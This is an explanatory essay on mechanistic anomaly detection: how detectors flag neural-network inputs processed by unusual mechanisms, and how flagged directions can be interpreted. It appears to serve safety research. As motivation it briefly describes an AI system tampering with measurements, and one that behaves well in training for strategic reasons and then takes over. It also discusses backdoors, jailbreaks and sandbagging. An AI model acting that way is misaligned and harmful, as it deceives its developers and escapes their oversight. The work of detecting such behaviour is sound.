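# Interpreting the anomalies that detectors flag inside neural networks

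## What does it mean to interpret an anomaly, and why was it proposed?

Mechanistic anomaly detection (MAD) aims to flag inputs on which a neural network produces its output for different reasons than it does on ordinary inputs. A typical detector records the network's internal activity on a set of trusted inputs, compares the activity on each new input with that record, and flags the input if the difference is large. Interpreting an anomaly means finding out which part of the internal activity was unusual on the flagged input and what that part represents.

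A network processes an input in layers. Each layer computes a long list of numbers, its activations, which researchers treat as a vector. A direction is a vector *u* of length one in the same space, and the component of an activation vector *a* along *u* is their dot product, *a · u*. Networks often represent a property of the input, such as the language of a sentence, by a direction, so that the component along it is large when the property is present and small when it is absent. Researchers call such a property a feature. A detector's output may show that the component along some *u* was far larger than on any trusted input. Until someone works out which feature *u* carries, if any, this result describes only the geometry of the activations.

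### The detection task

*Concrete empirical research projects in mechanistic anomaly detection* (Jenner, Rehnberg and Daniels, 2024) defines the task in a form that experimenters can use. The task involves a function, in practice a neural network, and two distributions of inputs: trusted inputs, on which the network's behaviour is assumed to be normal, and untrusted inputs, some normal and some anomalous. The detector's builder has the network and a sample of trusted inputs (the trusted set). They may also have untrusted inputs, but no labels showing which of these are anomalous. With labels, the problem would be ordinary supervised classification.

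The standard example comes from Paul Christiano, who introduced the problem in the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (2022). A diamond lies in a vault, cameras watch it, and a machine-learning model predicts what the cameras will show over the next hour. The owner cares about the diamond but can only check the predicted pictures. If a robber takes the diamond and puts a screen showing an image of it in front of the cameras, a good model accounts for the screen and correctly predicts that the cameras will show a diamond, just as it would if the diamond were still there.

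The two cases may well differ inside the model. Suppose the model first computes the state of the vault (diamond safe, diamond gone behind a screen, or diamond gone with no screen) and then computes the picture. The first two states produce the same picture, so nobody can tell them apart from the output, but their activations in the first step still differ. If the trusted set contains no tampering, the activations for "gone behind a screen" never occur in it, so a detector could flag them. Real networks may not separate these steps so neatly, and Christiano himself called the strategy "a vague hope".

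Christiano lists several less exotic cases involving language models. In one, a character in a story answers a factual question wrongly. The model may have written the wrong answer because it lacks the fact, or because it represents the character internally as someone who would not know or would lie. The output is the same in either case. In the cases that worry safety researchers, the same behavior can also have different causes. Jenner and colleagues give two examples: an AI system that tampers with measurements so that a bad situation looks good, and one that performs well throughout training for strategic reasons, then turns on its developers once it is able to take over.

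MAD differs from the older problem of detecting out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs, which are unlike the data used to fit the model or detector. Christiano explains the difference with a function *f*, a training set *D* and a new input *x\**. He asks how much of the deviation *f(x\*) − E[f]*, the gap between the new output and the average output on *D*, comes from the same reasons that make *f* vary across *D*, and how much comes from new ones. A network can process an innocuous input abnormally or a very odd input normally. Mark Xu, then a researcher at the Alignment Research Center, gave a simple example of the second case in a 2023 interview with Daniel Filan. A network that has learned to add receives two numbers larger than any in its training data and adds them with the same algorithm. A good detector should not flag this input, because the network processes it with the usual mechanism.

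Some anomalies are harmless. Xu's rule of thumb was to flag anything that stayed constant throughout training and then changed. He conceded to Filan that this flags too much. For example, if every date in training fell before 2023, the first date in 2024 would be flagged. He thought this was tolerable when new inputs come from the same distribution as the trusted ones, because with a million trusted samples the rate of false alarms should be around one in a million. That guarantee no longer holds if the distribution changes. Filan raised the case of an AI system that invents new drugs because people asked it to keep them healthy, which is novel but welcome. Xu called the difficulty of ruling out bad novelty without ruling out good novelty "in some sense, the heart of the issue".

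Jenner and colleagues note that there is no agreed formal definition of an anomalous mechanism, and that finding one is arguably the biggest part of the problem. The Alignment Research Center has looked for a definition through heuristic arguments, a way of formalising explanations that fall short of proof. Experimenters instead pick a stand-in they can compute, and most use distance in activation space. Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, make small random changes to the network's parameters and check whether its loss (a measure of error) on a new input rises and falls together with its loss on trusted inputs. They treat weak correlation as a sign of a different mechanism. Their score doesn't use activations, so it gives no direction in activation space to interpret.

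### Why detect first and interpret later?

MAD began as a way to avoid interpretation. Suppose researchers have found a partial wiring diagram of the network that accounts for its output on trusted inputs. An interpretability researcher would then label the parts, for example as tracking the diamond or the lighting. MAD doesn't need the labels, because the diagram is enough to detect that the output on a new input depends on something outside it. Jenner and colleagues therefore describe MAD as similar to mechanistic interpretability (the effort to reverse-engineer networks into parts that people can understand), but without the requirement of human understanding.

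Later writers kept that division of labour. The survey *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) says that deep descriptions of individual mechanisms may be unnecessary as long as the anomalies can be detected. It adds that researchers still need a sound way to split a network into mechanisms. Current methods, which rewrite activations as sums of a few learned directions, identify what is active but not the mechanism that activated it. Keenan and colleagues regard the full reverse-engineering of large models as intractable and limit MAD to flagging anomalies before "handing off to interpretability methods for further examination". The 2024 proposal concerns this hand-off, not the separate dispute over whether it was wise to give up understanding at the detection stage.

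That proposal, "Interpreting anomalies", is three sentences long and is the seventh of twelve project ideas in the post by Jenner and colleagues. Its heading credits Jordan Taylor, although Jenner wrote most of the post. The proposal starts from the observation that many MAD methods can pinpoint what made the activations on an input anomalous, such as an unusually large component in one direction (how they do so depends on the detector's arithmetic). The first suggested use is that this "might let us find interesting aspects of the model to interpret." The other two uses, deciding whether a given anomaly was bad and debugging the detectors, serve MAD itself.

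The post does not elaborate on these uses, but we can infer what each would involve. A large network contains far more directions than anyone has time to study, so a direction that stays small on every trusted input and becomes large on a handful of others is a reasonable place to look. In the vault example, that direction might represent the screen. Interpretation would also help people judge anomalies. In Xu's calendar example, a flag caused by the date and a flag caused by a screen could have the same score, but a person who knew what each direction represented would dismiss the first and call the police about the second. Finally, interpretation could help with debugging, because a detector can do well on a benchmark by relying on an accidental pattern in the data, and the direction behind its flags may reveal that pattern.

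Two other ideas on the same list put interpretability work before detection. One is to solve MAD tasks with interpretability tools. The other is to run simple detectors on the output of sparse autoencoders, networks trained to rewrite activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Taylor suggests running the detector first. It can be crude, and people then examine only what it flags. This seems to save considerable effort, provided the flagged directions mean something.

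The item does not settle whether that proviso holds. It also specifies no experiment, model or detector, no test of whether an interpretation is correct, and no result that would count against any of the three uses. It is a suggestion, so it would be unfair to judge it by the standard of a research plan.

Jenner, Rehnberg and Daniels do not appear to have followed it up in public. Their post belongs to a series on the forum LessWrong, *Empirical mechanistic anomaly detection*, which in June 2026 still held only its two posts from 2024. Taylor does not appear to have followed it up either, and Taylor's list of posts, as of May 2026, has nothing on interpreting anomalies. Taylor worked on MAD as Jenner's intern at the Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence in Berkeley, where the aim was to flag jailbreaks and backdoors (hidden triggers that switch on bad behaviour) as they happened.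 Taylor has since moved to the UK AI Security Institute and writes mostly about sandbagging (deliberate underperformance) and whether models can tell that they are being evaluated.

The group did release *cupbearer*, a Python library of MAD tasks and detectors built so that anyone can test a new detector against existing tasks. Jenner, now at Google DeepMind, later listed the time he spent on it among his research mistakes. He wrote that he had concentrated too early on growing the field and "should have just tried to get interesting results first".

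### The quirky-model test bed

EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, built its MAD experiments on a version of *cupbearer* and, in its first *mechanistic anomaly detection research update*, thanked Jenner for ideas. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025) gives the fullest account of those experiments. Researchers know which inputs are anomalous in this test bed, which they cannot know in the vault.

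A quirky model is a language model fine-tuned (trained further) to behave in two ways depending on a name in the prompt. It should answer as well as it can if the prompt mentions Alice, and apply a faulty rule if the prompt mentions Bob. Alex Mallen and colleagues created the original datasets in 2024, with questions rated by difficulty that cover capital cities, populations, hemispheres, science, the sentiment of a text, logical inference between sentences, and several kinds of arithmetic.

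Johnston and colleagues spotted a flaw in this design. Every normal prompt used the name Alice and every quirky one the name Bob, so a detector fitted on Alice prompts could score well just by detecting the different name. They replaced the two names with 16 Alice-like and 16 Bob-like ones. Detection on Mistral was then at least as hard as before on every dataset they compared except modular addition, and in many cases much harder. The flaw is a small example of what interpretation was meant to expose under the 2024 proposal, but Johnston and colleagues found it by thinking about their data, without interpreting any direction.

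They then divided the questions as follows.

| | Trusted set | Test set |
|---|---|---|
| Characters | Alice-like only | Alice-like and Bob-like |
| Names | the first four Alice-like names | the last twelve names of each kind |
| Difficulty | below the 25th percentile | above the 75th percentile |
| Role | to fit the detector | to score the detector |

Every test question is deliberately harder than anything in the trusted set, and every test name is new to the detector, so all the test inputs are OOD to some degree. A detector that responded only to difficulty or to unfamiliar names would flag both Alice-like and Bob-like prompts. To succeed, it must tell the two apart by how the model handles them.

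The models are Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral AI's Mistral 7B v0.1, each fine-tuned separately on each dataset. They have 8 and 7 billion parameters, which was small even when they were released. The fine-tuning data included easy and hard questions and both kinds of character. The models often learned to answer correctly before they learned the faulty rule. In the online setting, the detector's builder has only the trusted set, while in the easier offline setting the builder also has the unlabeled test inputs.

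Johnston and colleagues measure success by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. If *s* is the detector's anomaly score, *x⁺* a random anomalous input and *x⁻* a random normal one, then

AUROC = P( *s(x⁺)* > *s(x⁻)* ).

An AUROC of 1 means that every anomalous input scores higher than every normal one, and 0.5 is what random scoring would achieve. AUROC measures only how well a detector ranks inputs and doesn't set a threshold for flagging them. A detector with a high AUROC can still overwhelm its users with false alarms when anomalies are rare.

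The test bed has flaws that affect how its detectors' findings can be interpreted. Some models never learned the quirk. Mistral failed on modular addition, for instance, and Llama failed on the science and hemisphere questions. Johnston and colleagues say they excluded such model-task pairs from the results, but their appendix still gives scores for these three. In the science dataset, the answer is "true" for over 99% of the easy questions and "false" for over 99% of the hard test questions, so a detector may be reacting to the change in answer.

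On many questions, the faulty rule that a Bob-like prompt triggers happens to give the right answer, so the two characters agree. A detector that picked up only on wrong answers would drop to chance on those questions. The standard distance-based detector scores slightly higher on them, with an average AUROC of 0.828 on Mistral and 0.750 on Llama, compared with 0.790 and 0.712 where the characters disagree. So it is responding to something other than the answer. That could be the faulty rule at work, which MAD is meant to detect, or a trace of the kind of name in the prompt. The score would be the same either way, so telling the two apart requires looking at the directions that produced it.

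## How can a detector say what made an activation anomalous?

The distance-based detector in the quirky-model experiments starts from two statistics of the trusted activations at a layer. One is their mean, *μ*. The other is their covariance matrix, *Σ*, which records how much each coordinate varies and how the coordinates vary together. If *a* is a new activation and *d = a − μ* is its deviation from the trusted mean, the anomaly score is the squared Mahalanobis distance:

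*M²* = *dᵀ Σ⁻¹ d*

Unlike ordinary distance, which depends only on a deviation's length, Mahalanobis distance gives more weight to deviations in directions along which trusted activations hardly vary. The detector outputs a single number, but it is a sum, so we can ask which terms made it large. We can write the sum in more than one way, and the answer depends on which we choose.

### Two ways to split the score

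One way uses the eigenvectors of *Σ*. These are perpendicular directions *v₁, v₂, …* along which the trusted activations are uncorrelated, and the eigenvalue *λⱼ* is the variance along *vⱼ*. In these terms,

*M²* = *(v₁ · d)²/λ₁* + *(v₂ · d)²/λ₂* + …

Each term in the sum is the squared number of standard deviations between the activation and the trusted mean along one eigenvector. Taylor's example in *Concrete empirical research projects in mechanistic anomaly detection*, an unusually large component in one direction, corresponds to one large term.

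The other way gives each coordinate of the activation vector its own share. Two statisticians at TU Wien, Mayrhofer and Filzmoser (2022), in *Multivariate outlier explanations using Shapley values and Mahalanobis distances*, derive it from the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players. The rule averages what a player adds on joining each possible group of the others. Here the players are coordinates, and a group's payoff is the squared distance of an artificial activation in which the group's coordinates keep their actual values and all the others sit at the trusted mean. With *p* coordinates, this would normally mean averaging over 2^(*p*−1) groups for each one. But the squared distance contains only products of two coordinates at a time, so the average collapses to

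*φᵢ* = *dᵢ (Σ⁻¹d)ᵢ*

These shares add up to *M²*. For this choice of payoff, they are the only split of that total that treats interchangeable coordinates equally and never lowers a coordinate's share when that coordinate adds more to every group.

Suppose an activation has two coordinates, each with variance 1, and their correlation is 0.9. The eigenvectors point along (1, 1), with variance 1.9, and along (1, −1), with variance 0.1. The table shows both splits for three deviations.

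| Deviation | Length | Score | Share along (1, 1) | Share along (1, −1) | Share of coordinate 1 | Share of coordinate 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, −1) | 1.4 | 20 | 0 | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| (2, 2) | 2.8 | 4.2 | 4.2 | 0 | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| (2, 1) | 2.2 | 7.4 | 2.4 | 5.0 | 11.6 | −4.2 |

The first row is unusual because the two coordinates moved in opposite directions when they normally move together, even though each is only one standard deviation from its mean. The second deviation is twice as long but scores about a fifth as much, because both coordinates moved the usual way. If the trusted activations follow a normal distribution, about one in eight of them will score 4.2 or more, and only about one in 22,000 will score 20 or more.

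The eigenvector split assigns all of the first anomaly to one direction. A reader might take the coordinate split, 10 and 10, to mean that both coordinates were far from normal. To avoid this, Mayrhofer and Filzmoser split the shares further into terms for pairs of coordinates. For the deviation (1, −1), the pair accounts for almost 19 of the 20 points. This works well with two coordinates, but the layers of Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B have 4,096, which makes more than eight million pairs.

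The last row shows that a share can be negative. When the first coordinate is at 2, a second coordinate at 1 makes the activation less anomalous, since (2, 0) would score 21.1. Setting a coordinate to its mean is equivalent to leaving it out of the analysis only if the coordinates are uncorrelated, though Mayrhofer and Filzmoser write that the two are equivalent. With the second coordinate left out, the first has variance 1 and a deviation of 2, so it scores 4 rather than 21.1. The shares therefore depend partly on comparisons with artificial activations that may be more anomalous than the real one.

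### The explanation depends on the basis

Changing the basis, the set of axes in which we write the activations, does not change the Mahalanobis score. If we multiply every activation by an invertible matrix *A*, the deviation *d* becomes *Ad*, the covariance *Σ* becomes *AΣAᵀ*, and *A* cancels out of the formula. Mayrhofer, Radojičić and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Outlier Detection for Multivariate Functional Data*, prove a version of this result for data that consist of curves.

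The terms of the sum do change. If we rotate the axes in the example to lie along the eigenvectors, the coordinate shares of the first deviation go from 10 and 10 to 0 and 20. Rotation leaves the eigenvector shares unchanged, but a change of units can alter them. If we instead multiply the second original coordinate by ten, the deviation becomes (1, −10). Its score is still 20 and its coordinate shares are still 10 and 10, but its eigenvector shares change from 0 and 20 to about 1 and 19, and the low-variance eigenvector now lies almost along the first axis.

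A single direction always accounts for the entire score. The activation lies more standard deviations from the trusted mean along *Σ⁻¹d* than along any other direction, and the square of that number is exactly *M²*. Mayrhofer and Filzmoser mention an earlier method, by Debruyne and colleagues, that estimates such a direction using a regression on only a few coordinates. They note that it doesn't divide the score into shares.

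Every flagged input has some direction along which its component was unusually large, whether or not the network uses that direction to represent anything. This weakens the claim that a detector has "pinpointed" something. Researchers need an independent reason to think that their basis matches the network's features before they treat the direction as a clue to what was anomalous. EleutherAI's researchers used the eigenvectors of the covariance matrix, but wrote that they had "no strong reason" to expect these to be a great basis for anomaly detection.

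### Low-variance directions

Because the score divides by the variance, directions in which trusted activations barely vary can dominate it, and sometimes they should. In *SPECTRE*, Hayase, Kong and colleagues (2021) looked for training images that an attacker had altered to plant a backdoor in an image classifier. An older defence checked only the direction in which the network's activations varied most. It failed against most of the attacks they tried, because the direction separating altered images from clean ones often had low variance.

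But an unusual direction may have little to do with the network's answer. *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?* (2020) describes an experiment on the final layer of another image classifier. The layer's principal components are the eigenvectors of the covariance matrix, ordered by variance. Classification was 94.1% accurate using only the first nine components, but only 20.5% accurate using the 10th to the 512th. Yet OOD and adversarial images (images altered to fool the classifier) varied more than normal images even along the low-variance components. This is a serious limitation for MAD, because a person who interpreted one of those components might learn that the image was odd without learning why the network classified it as it did.

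The largest terms in the sum may also reflect sampling error, and a researcher could spend a long time trying to interpret them. Hayase and colleagues had activations with 4,096 dimensions but only 5,000 images per class. For normally distributed data of that size, the standard formula for the inverse of an estimated covariance matrix implies that the images used to fit the detector score about 4,100 on average, while new, non-anomalous images score about 22,700. Most of the excess comes from directions whose variance the sample understates. If there are fewer samples than dimensions, some of the estimated variances are zero and *Σ⁻¹* does not exist.

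One remedy is to keep only the directions with the most variance, but this can discard the direction that matters. When EleutherAI's researchers did this on Mistral, average AUROC fell from 0.871 to 0.796. It fell from 0.988 to 0.754 on questions about hemispheres but rose from 0.568 to 0.673 on those about logical inference. On average, then, the discarded directions contained useful signal, even though they are the hardest to estimate.

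When a detector combines scores from several layers, an explanation of the combined score has to identify the layers responsible as well as the directions. On the population questions, the Mahalanobis detector's AUROC on Mistral averaged 0.635 across single layers but reached 1.000 when the researchers combined the layers' scores.

### What other detectors can point to

#### Quantum entropy

A single input may look ordinary even though a group of inputs shares an unusual bias. Dong, Hopkins and Li (2019) designed a score for such cases in *Quantum Entropy Scoring for Fast Robust Mean Estimation and Improved Outlier Detection*. The version in the quirky-model experiments first whitens the activations, rescaling them so that the trusted ones have variance 1 in every direction. The squared length of a whitened activation *w* is its Mahalanobis score. The detector then computes the covariance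 matrix *C* of the whitened activations from a batch of untrusted inputs. If *C* has a variance well above 1 in some direction, the batch varies more in that direction than the trusted set does.

In the form that Hayase and colleagues use, the score is

*τ* = *wᵀQw* / Tr(*Q*), where *Q* = exp( *α(C − I)* / (‖*C*‖ − 1) )

Here *I* is the identity matrix, ‖*C*‖ is the largest eigenvalue of *C*, and Tr(*Q*) is the sum of the eigenvalues of *Q*. The parameter *α* sets how much extra weight the score gives to directions of excess variance. At *α* = 0, the score equals the Mahalanobis score divided by the number of dimensions. In the limit of large *α*, the score depends only on the direction of greatest excess variance. Hayase and colleagues set *α* to 4, which gives that direction about 55 times the weight of one with no excess variance.

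This detector can therefore point to a direction that many untrusted inputs share, which is a better lead than a quirk of one input. But the top direction may not capture the whole anomaly. In one of Hayase and colleagues' tests, filtering by the top direction alone left 97 of 250 altered images, while filtering with *α* = 0 left 69 and with *α* = 4 left 30. The method also needs a batch of untrusted inputs, so it can't explain the first anomaly that arrives. And if the batch is harder than the trusted set, as in the quirky-model tests, some of the excess variance may come from that difference in difficulty.

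#### Sparse autoencoders

An SAE provides a basis before detection begins. Each entry in its dictionary, called a latent, is either active or inactive on a given input. Johnston and colleagues count the latents that are active on a test input but were never active on the trusted set. The list of those latents is the explanation, and researchers can study the other texts that activate each one.

This count ignores how active a latent is, so a familiar latent at ten times its usual strength adds nothing. Johnston and colleagues also tried a Mahalanobis score that accounts for strength and treats latents as independent. This makes the covariance matrix diagonal, so the score's two splits are identical and no latent has a negative share.

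EleutherAI's researchers had SAEs for only two layers of Llama, the 23rd and 29th, and had trained them on the base model, before the quirky fine-tuning. If the fine-tuning created a new mechanism, the SAEs may have no latent for it.

#### Attribution patching

The detectors above measure how unusual the activations are, regardless of their effect on the output. Attribution patching estimates that effect. Let *m* be the difference between the model's scores for "Yes" and "No", and *h* the output of one component of the network. If we replaced *h* with some reference value *h′*, such as its average, the change in *m* would be approximately

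*Δm* ≈ *(h′ − h) · ∂m/∂h*

The gradient *∂m/∂h* is the sensitivity of *m* to small changes in *h*. The formula treats this sensitivity as constant between *h* and *h′*, so it can be wrong when *h′* is far from *h*. With the formula, the researcher doesn't have to run the model again for every component.

In the quirky-model experiments, the components were mostly attention heads, the units that move information between positions in the text. Each layer gives a list of estimated effects, one per head, and a Mahalanobis detector can use that list instead of the activations. The coordinate shares then correspond to heads, so they indicate which heads had an unusual influence on the answer, but not what those heads represent.

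In a separate test, EleutherAI's researchers paired Alice prompts with otherwise identical Bob prompts and estimated the effect of swapping activations along single connections. On several datasets, one connection between the multilayer perceptrons of layers 30 and 31 appeared to play a large role in switching between the two characters. Multilayer perceptrons are the blocks that process each position separately, so a detector that patches only attention heads could not have found this connection. The test can't serve as a detector because it requires known anomalies, but it suggests that there is a specific part of the network to find.

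#### Local outlier factor

The local outlier factor (LOF) compares how densely trusted activations cluster around a new activation with how densely they cluster around its nearest neighbours. An input in a relatively empty region gets a high score. The score is a ratio of densities, so it can't be split into contributions from separate directions. A researcher could subtract the nearest trusted activation from the new one and study the difference, but this step isn't part of LOF, and the researcher would again have to choose a basis.

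### How well the detectors perform, and whether they agree

Johnston and colleagues report these average AUROCs across the quirky datasets. A dash means that they give no result.

| Detector | What it can point to | Mistral | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis on activations | Eigenvectors or coordinates | 0.816 | 0.741 |
| LOF on activations | Nothing by itself | 0.846 | 0.762 |
| Quantum entropy on activations (offline) | Directions of excess variance in a batch | 0.936 | 0.791 |
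| Count of new SAE latents | Latents | – | 0.737 |
| Mahalanobis on SAE latents, treated as independent | Latents | – | 0.729 |
| Mahalanobis on attributions | Attention heads | 0.827 | 0.639 |
| LOF on attributions | Nothing by itself | 0.850 | 0.730 |

The best detector has an advantage because it uses the unlabeled test inputs. Among the activation-based detectors that don't use them, LOF does best on both models but is the only one that offers no explanation. It outperforms the Mahalanobis detector only by a small margin.

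Johnston and colleagues also asked whether different detectors succeed on the same datasets and layers. The Mahalanobis detector's performance correlated at 0.97 with that of LOF on activations and at 0.99 with that of the SAE count, but at only 0.60 with that of LOF on attributions. They take the high correlations to suggest that most detectors based on activations "end up drawing the same distinctions".

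I think that goes further than the evidence. Each point in their comparison is a detector fitted on one dataset at one layer, not an individual input, so two detectors could both reach an AUROC of 0.8 on a dataset while making mistakes on different questions. Also, on Llama, the only model with SAE results, the average AUROC is at least 0.89 on each of the five arithmetic datasets and at most 0.53 on each of the other five. Any two detectors that do well on arithmetic and badly elsewhere will be highly correlated.

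There is a simpler reason for the detectors to succeed in the same places. Where the Alice and Bob activations lie far apart, almost any measure of distance will separate them. EleutherAI's researchers measured the squared distance between the two groups' averages, divided by the total variance. With a few exceptions, this ratio predicted the Mahalanobis detector's AUROC very well. The researchers also passed the activations through a normalising flow, a learned invertible map to a simpler distribution. Unlike a linear map, the flow could have changed the Mahalanobis results, but they stayed almost the same on every dataset.

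These results are mildly encouraging for anyone who wants readable explanations. On Llama, replacing raw activations with the count of new SAE latents lowered the average AUROC only from 0.741 to 0.737, so researchers can choose a basis for its readability and lose little detection performance. They should then explain the SAE detector's own flags, because the correlation of 0.99 does not show that the latents account for a flag raised by the Mahalanobis detector. Showing that would require a comparison on individual inputs.

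The weaker correlation with attributions suggests that some anomalies show up more clearly in a component's effect than in the activations. On Mistral's logical-inference questions, EleutherAI's researchers got an AUROC of 0.908 from a Mahalanobis detector on attributions and 0.568 from one on activations. As they had described, this could happen if the model works out both Alice's answer and Bob's on every prompt and chooses between them at the end. The same latents could then be active for both characters and differ only in their effects on the output, so a list of new latents would miss the anomaly. Estimating the effect of each latent, instead of each attention head, would address this while keeping the explanation readable, but the published quirky-model experiments don't include that test. Combining attributions with activations did not help, as the average AUROC was 0.850, compared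 with 0.871 for activations alone.

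## How is a flagged direction given a meaning, and what has this revealed?

A direction in the quirky models is a list of 4,096 numbers, and nobody can tell what it means by reading the numbers. Researchers instead run many inputs through the network, record each activation's component along the direction, and collect the inputs with the most positive and most negative components. A person or a language model then looks for what these inputs share and writes a short label. The two groups usually need separate labels because they may be unrelated.

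The label is a guess, and one way to test it is to predict something from it. If it is right, new inputs that fit it should have extreme components, and other inputs should not. But a direction can track a property perfectly even if the network never uses it, so researchers also need to intervene. If *a* is the activation, *μ* the trusted mean and *u* the direction, they can replace *a* with

*a′* = *a* − [(*a* − *μ*) · *u*] *u*

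This returns the component along *u* to its trusted average and leaves the rest of the activation unchanged. The network then finishes its computation from *a′*. If the label for *u* is "the character is Bob-like", removing the unusual component on a Bob prompt should restore the correct answer, and adding it on an Alice prompt should produce Bob's faulty one. Changing the activation by the same amount along a random direction serves as a control, since a large enough change in any direction can disrupt a network.

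The first step is difficult in anomaly detection. The detector flagged the direction because no trusted input has a large component along it, so the trusted set can't supply good examples. If the detector has flagged only one input, that input may be the only example, and almost any label would fit it.

### A tentative reading of one component

EleutherAI's researchers came close to what Taylor proposed when they plotted the quirky Mistral model's activations on questions about city populations. At layer 16, the first principal component separated Bob-like prompts from Alice-like ones, and the second separated easy trusted prompts from hard but normal test prompts. The dataset defines difficulty as the negative logarithm of the population, so the researchers suggested the second component might track log population.

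They offered this only as a possibility and didn't test it. The trusted and test prompts also use different names, and the component could partly reflect those. A simple check would be to plot the component against population within the test set alone. A stronger test would be to remove the component and see whether the model's answers about city sizes change.

Other structure in the plots has no known meaning. At layer 1, the population prompts formed clear clusters that matched none of the categories the researchers knew, and more unexplained structure appeared by layer 28. On questions about sentiment, the layer 16 plots separated true answers from false ones but not Bob-like prompts from Alice-like ones. The researchers could see this only because they had categories to colour the points by.

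### WeightWatch's audit of three open models

The fullest example of labelling comes from Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*. Their method, WeightWatch, takes its directions from a model's parameters. It compares a fine-tuned model with the base model from which it came. If a layer multiplies an activation *a* by a weight matrix *W*, then fine-tuning changes the result by

(*W*_post − *W*_base) *a* = *σ₁*(*v₁ · a*) *u₁* + *σ₂*(*v₂ · a*) *u₂* + …

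This is the singular value decomposition of the weight change. The *u*'s are perpendicular unit vectors, and the *σ*'s, in decreasing order, give the size of the change along each. Zhong and Raghunathan expect the first few *u*'s to carry the main behaviours that fine-tuning introduced. They motivate this by showing that repeatedly training a matrix on one fixed input changes its output along a single direction. In each layer, they take the top 20 directions from each of the two matrices that produce the outputs of the attention heads and the multilayer perceptron.

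WeightWatch therefore differs from the 2024 proposal. Its directions reflect what fine-tuning changed, whereas a MAD detector's directions reflect what is unusual about an input. The audit uses no trusted set, although it does require the base model's weights. (Zhong and Raghunathan also use the directions to flag backdoors as they are triggered.)

They audited the chat versions of OLMo 7B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B by running the same million chatbot transcripts through each. For every direction, they found the 30 transcripts with the highest cosine similarity to it (the activation's component along the direction, divided by the activation's length) and the 30 with the lowest. They kept every third transcript, which left ten at each end, and cut each one off at the token (piece of text) where the extreme value occurred. GPT-5.1 then summarised each group of ten in at most ten English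 words.

A keyword search of these labels found the word "emoji" in 26 labels for Qwen, two for Llama and one for OLMo, which suggests that Qwen's fine-tuning had encouraged emoji. To check, Zhong and Raghunathan gave each model 50 prompts where emoji would be appropriate in the reply, such as a request for a birthday message to a best friend. Qwen used emoji in 50% of its replies, OLMo in 26% and Llama in 6%. As far as they know, nobody had documented this tendency in Qwen before.

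This is a real success because the labels came first and the behaviour might not have matched them. But the labels didn't indicate that OLMo would use emoji about four times as often as Llama. Some of the 26 labels are also vague. One, "Highlighted final tokens are ordinary multilingual words, characters, or emojis", would fit almost any text. Zhong and Raghunathan also didn't remove the emoji directions from Qwen to see whether the emoji went away. The result supports the audit as a whole more than it supports any single label.

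A second prediction did about as well. Llama had 18 labels containing "step", Qwen had 11 and OLMo had 3. When the models answered 30 competition mathematics problems without being told to reason step by step, the word "first" appeared in 77% of Qwen's answers, 70% of Llama's and 30% of OLMo's.

#### Comparison with OLMo's training data

OLMo's fine-tuning data is public, so Zhong and Raghunathan could also check the labels against it. They had a language model classify samples from the two datasets, one of example replies and one of preferences between replies.

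| Topic | Share of example replies | Share of preference data | OLMo labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | 5.57% | 7.30% | 37 |
| Refusals | 1.13% | 0.47% | 16 |
| Mathematics | 7.74% | 4.84% | 15 |
| Prompts for the image generator Midjourney | 0.13% | 0.10% | 3 |
| Poems | 0.97% | 1.27% | 3 |
| Marketing | 5.77% | 3.71% | 2 |
| Emoji | 0.13% | 0.07% | 1 |
| Politics | 3.74% | 1.74% | 0 |
| Chinese ideology | 0.10% | 0.13% | 0 |

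The labels match the data for some topics. Translation is common in both, and emoji are rare in both. The most striking match is Midjourney, which has labels even though it makes up only about one example in a thousand. But political content, which makes up 1.74% to 3.74% of the data, appears in no label, and marketing has an eighth as many labels as refusals despite being several times more common. Across the nine topics, the rank correlation between average share of the data and number of labels is only about 0.5.

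Zhong and Raghunathan reply that training on a topic need not change a model's behaviour. OLMo, for instance, was trained on plenty of mathematics but scores only 8.5% on a test of school-level word problems, compared with 80.6% for Llama 3 8B. That may well be true, but if the method can be working and still produce few labels for a topic with much data, then few labels for a topic with little data are only weak evidence that it works. They recommend relying mainly on behavioural checks, which seems right.

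The problem may also lie in the labelling step. Zhong and Raghunathan describe a Llama direction for which two of the ten sampled transcripts, including the most extreme, were about Chinese politics. The other eight covered subjects such as programming and Japanese grammar. GPT-5.1 labelled the direction "Truncations occur mid-sentence, highlighting boundary words or fragments." This label describes how the researchers had cut the transcripts and omits the politics. Around 40% of the labels for each model contain a word beginning with "end" or "conclusion", and many of these may be similar artefacts.

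They also searched the single most extreme transcript at each end of every direction, without using labels. The Chinese word for socialism appeared in 11 of OLMo's transcripts, 15 of Qwen's and 10 of Llama's, yet political labels appeared six times for Qwen and never for the other two. They note that this search is noisier, but it suggests that part of Qwen's apparent political focus depends on which topics remained in the summary.

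#### What the audit can't find

The audit can only find behaviour that occurs in the transcripts. If fine-tuning had planted a backdoor whose trigger appeared in none of the million transcripts, the weight change might still include a direction for it. But the ten transcripts that ranked highest along that direction would be ordinary texts, and GPT-5.1 would label those.

The relevant texts do show up when they are present. Zhong and Raghunathan ran the search on a model that other researchers had fine-tuned to forget the Harry Potter books. The phrase "Harry Potter" appeared in 94 of its extreme transcripts, compared with one to four for each of five other models. Those 94 were only 1.8% of the total, so an auditor who didn't know what to search for might have missed them.

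### Labels learned on normal inputs

Researchers can label the latents of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) before any anomaly appears. Karmacharya, Luschwitz and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, did this for two image classifiers trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in a thousand categories. Their detector, SAID, runs an SAE at each of four layers. It compares a new image's active latents with the average latents for the category the classifier predicts, and flags the image if the similarity is low.

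SAID detects OOD images well. On images of unfamiliar subjects, its average AUROC with a vision transformer was 0.924, compared with 0.894 for a Mahalanobis detector, the best of the seven other detectors tested. With an older type of network, SAID scored only 0.003 higher than the best alternative. These tests measure only OOD detection, not whether SAID can recognise an unusual mechanism behind a familiar-looking image.

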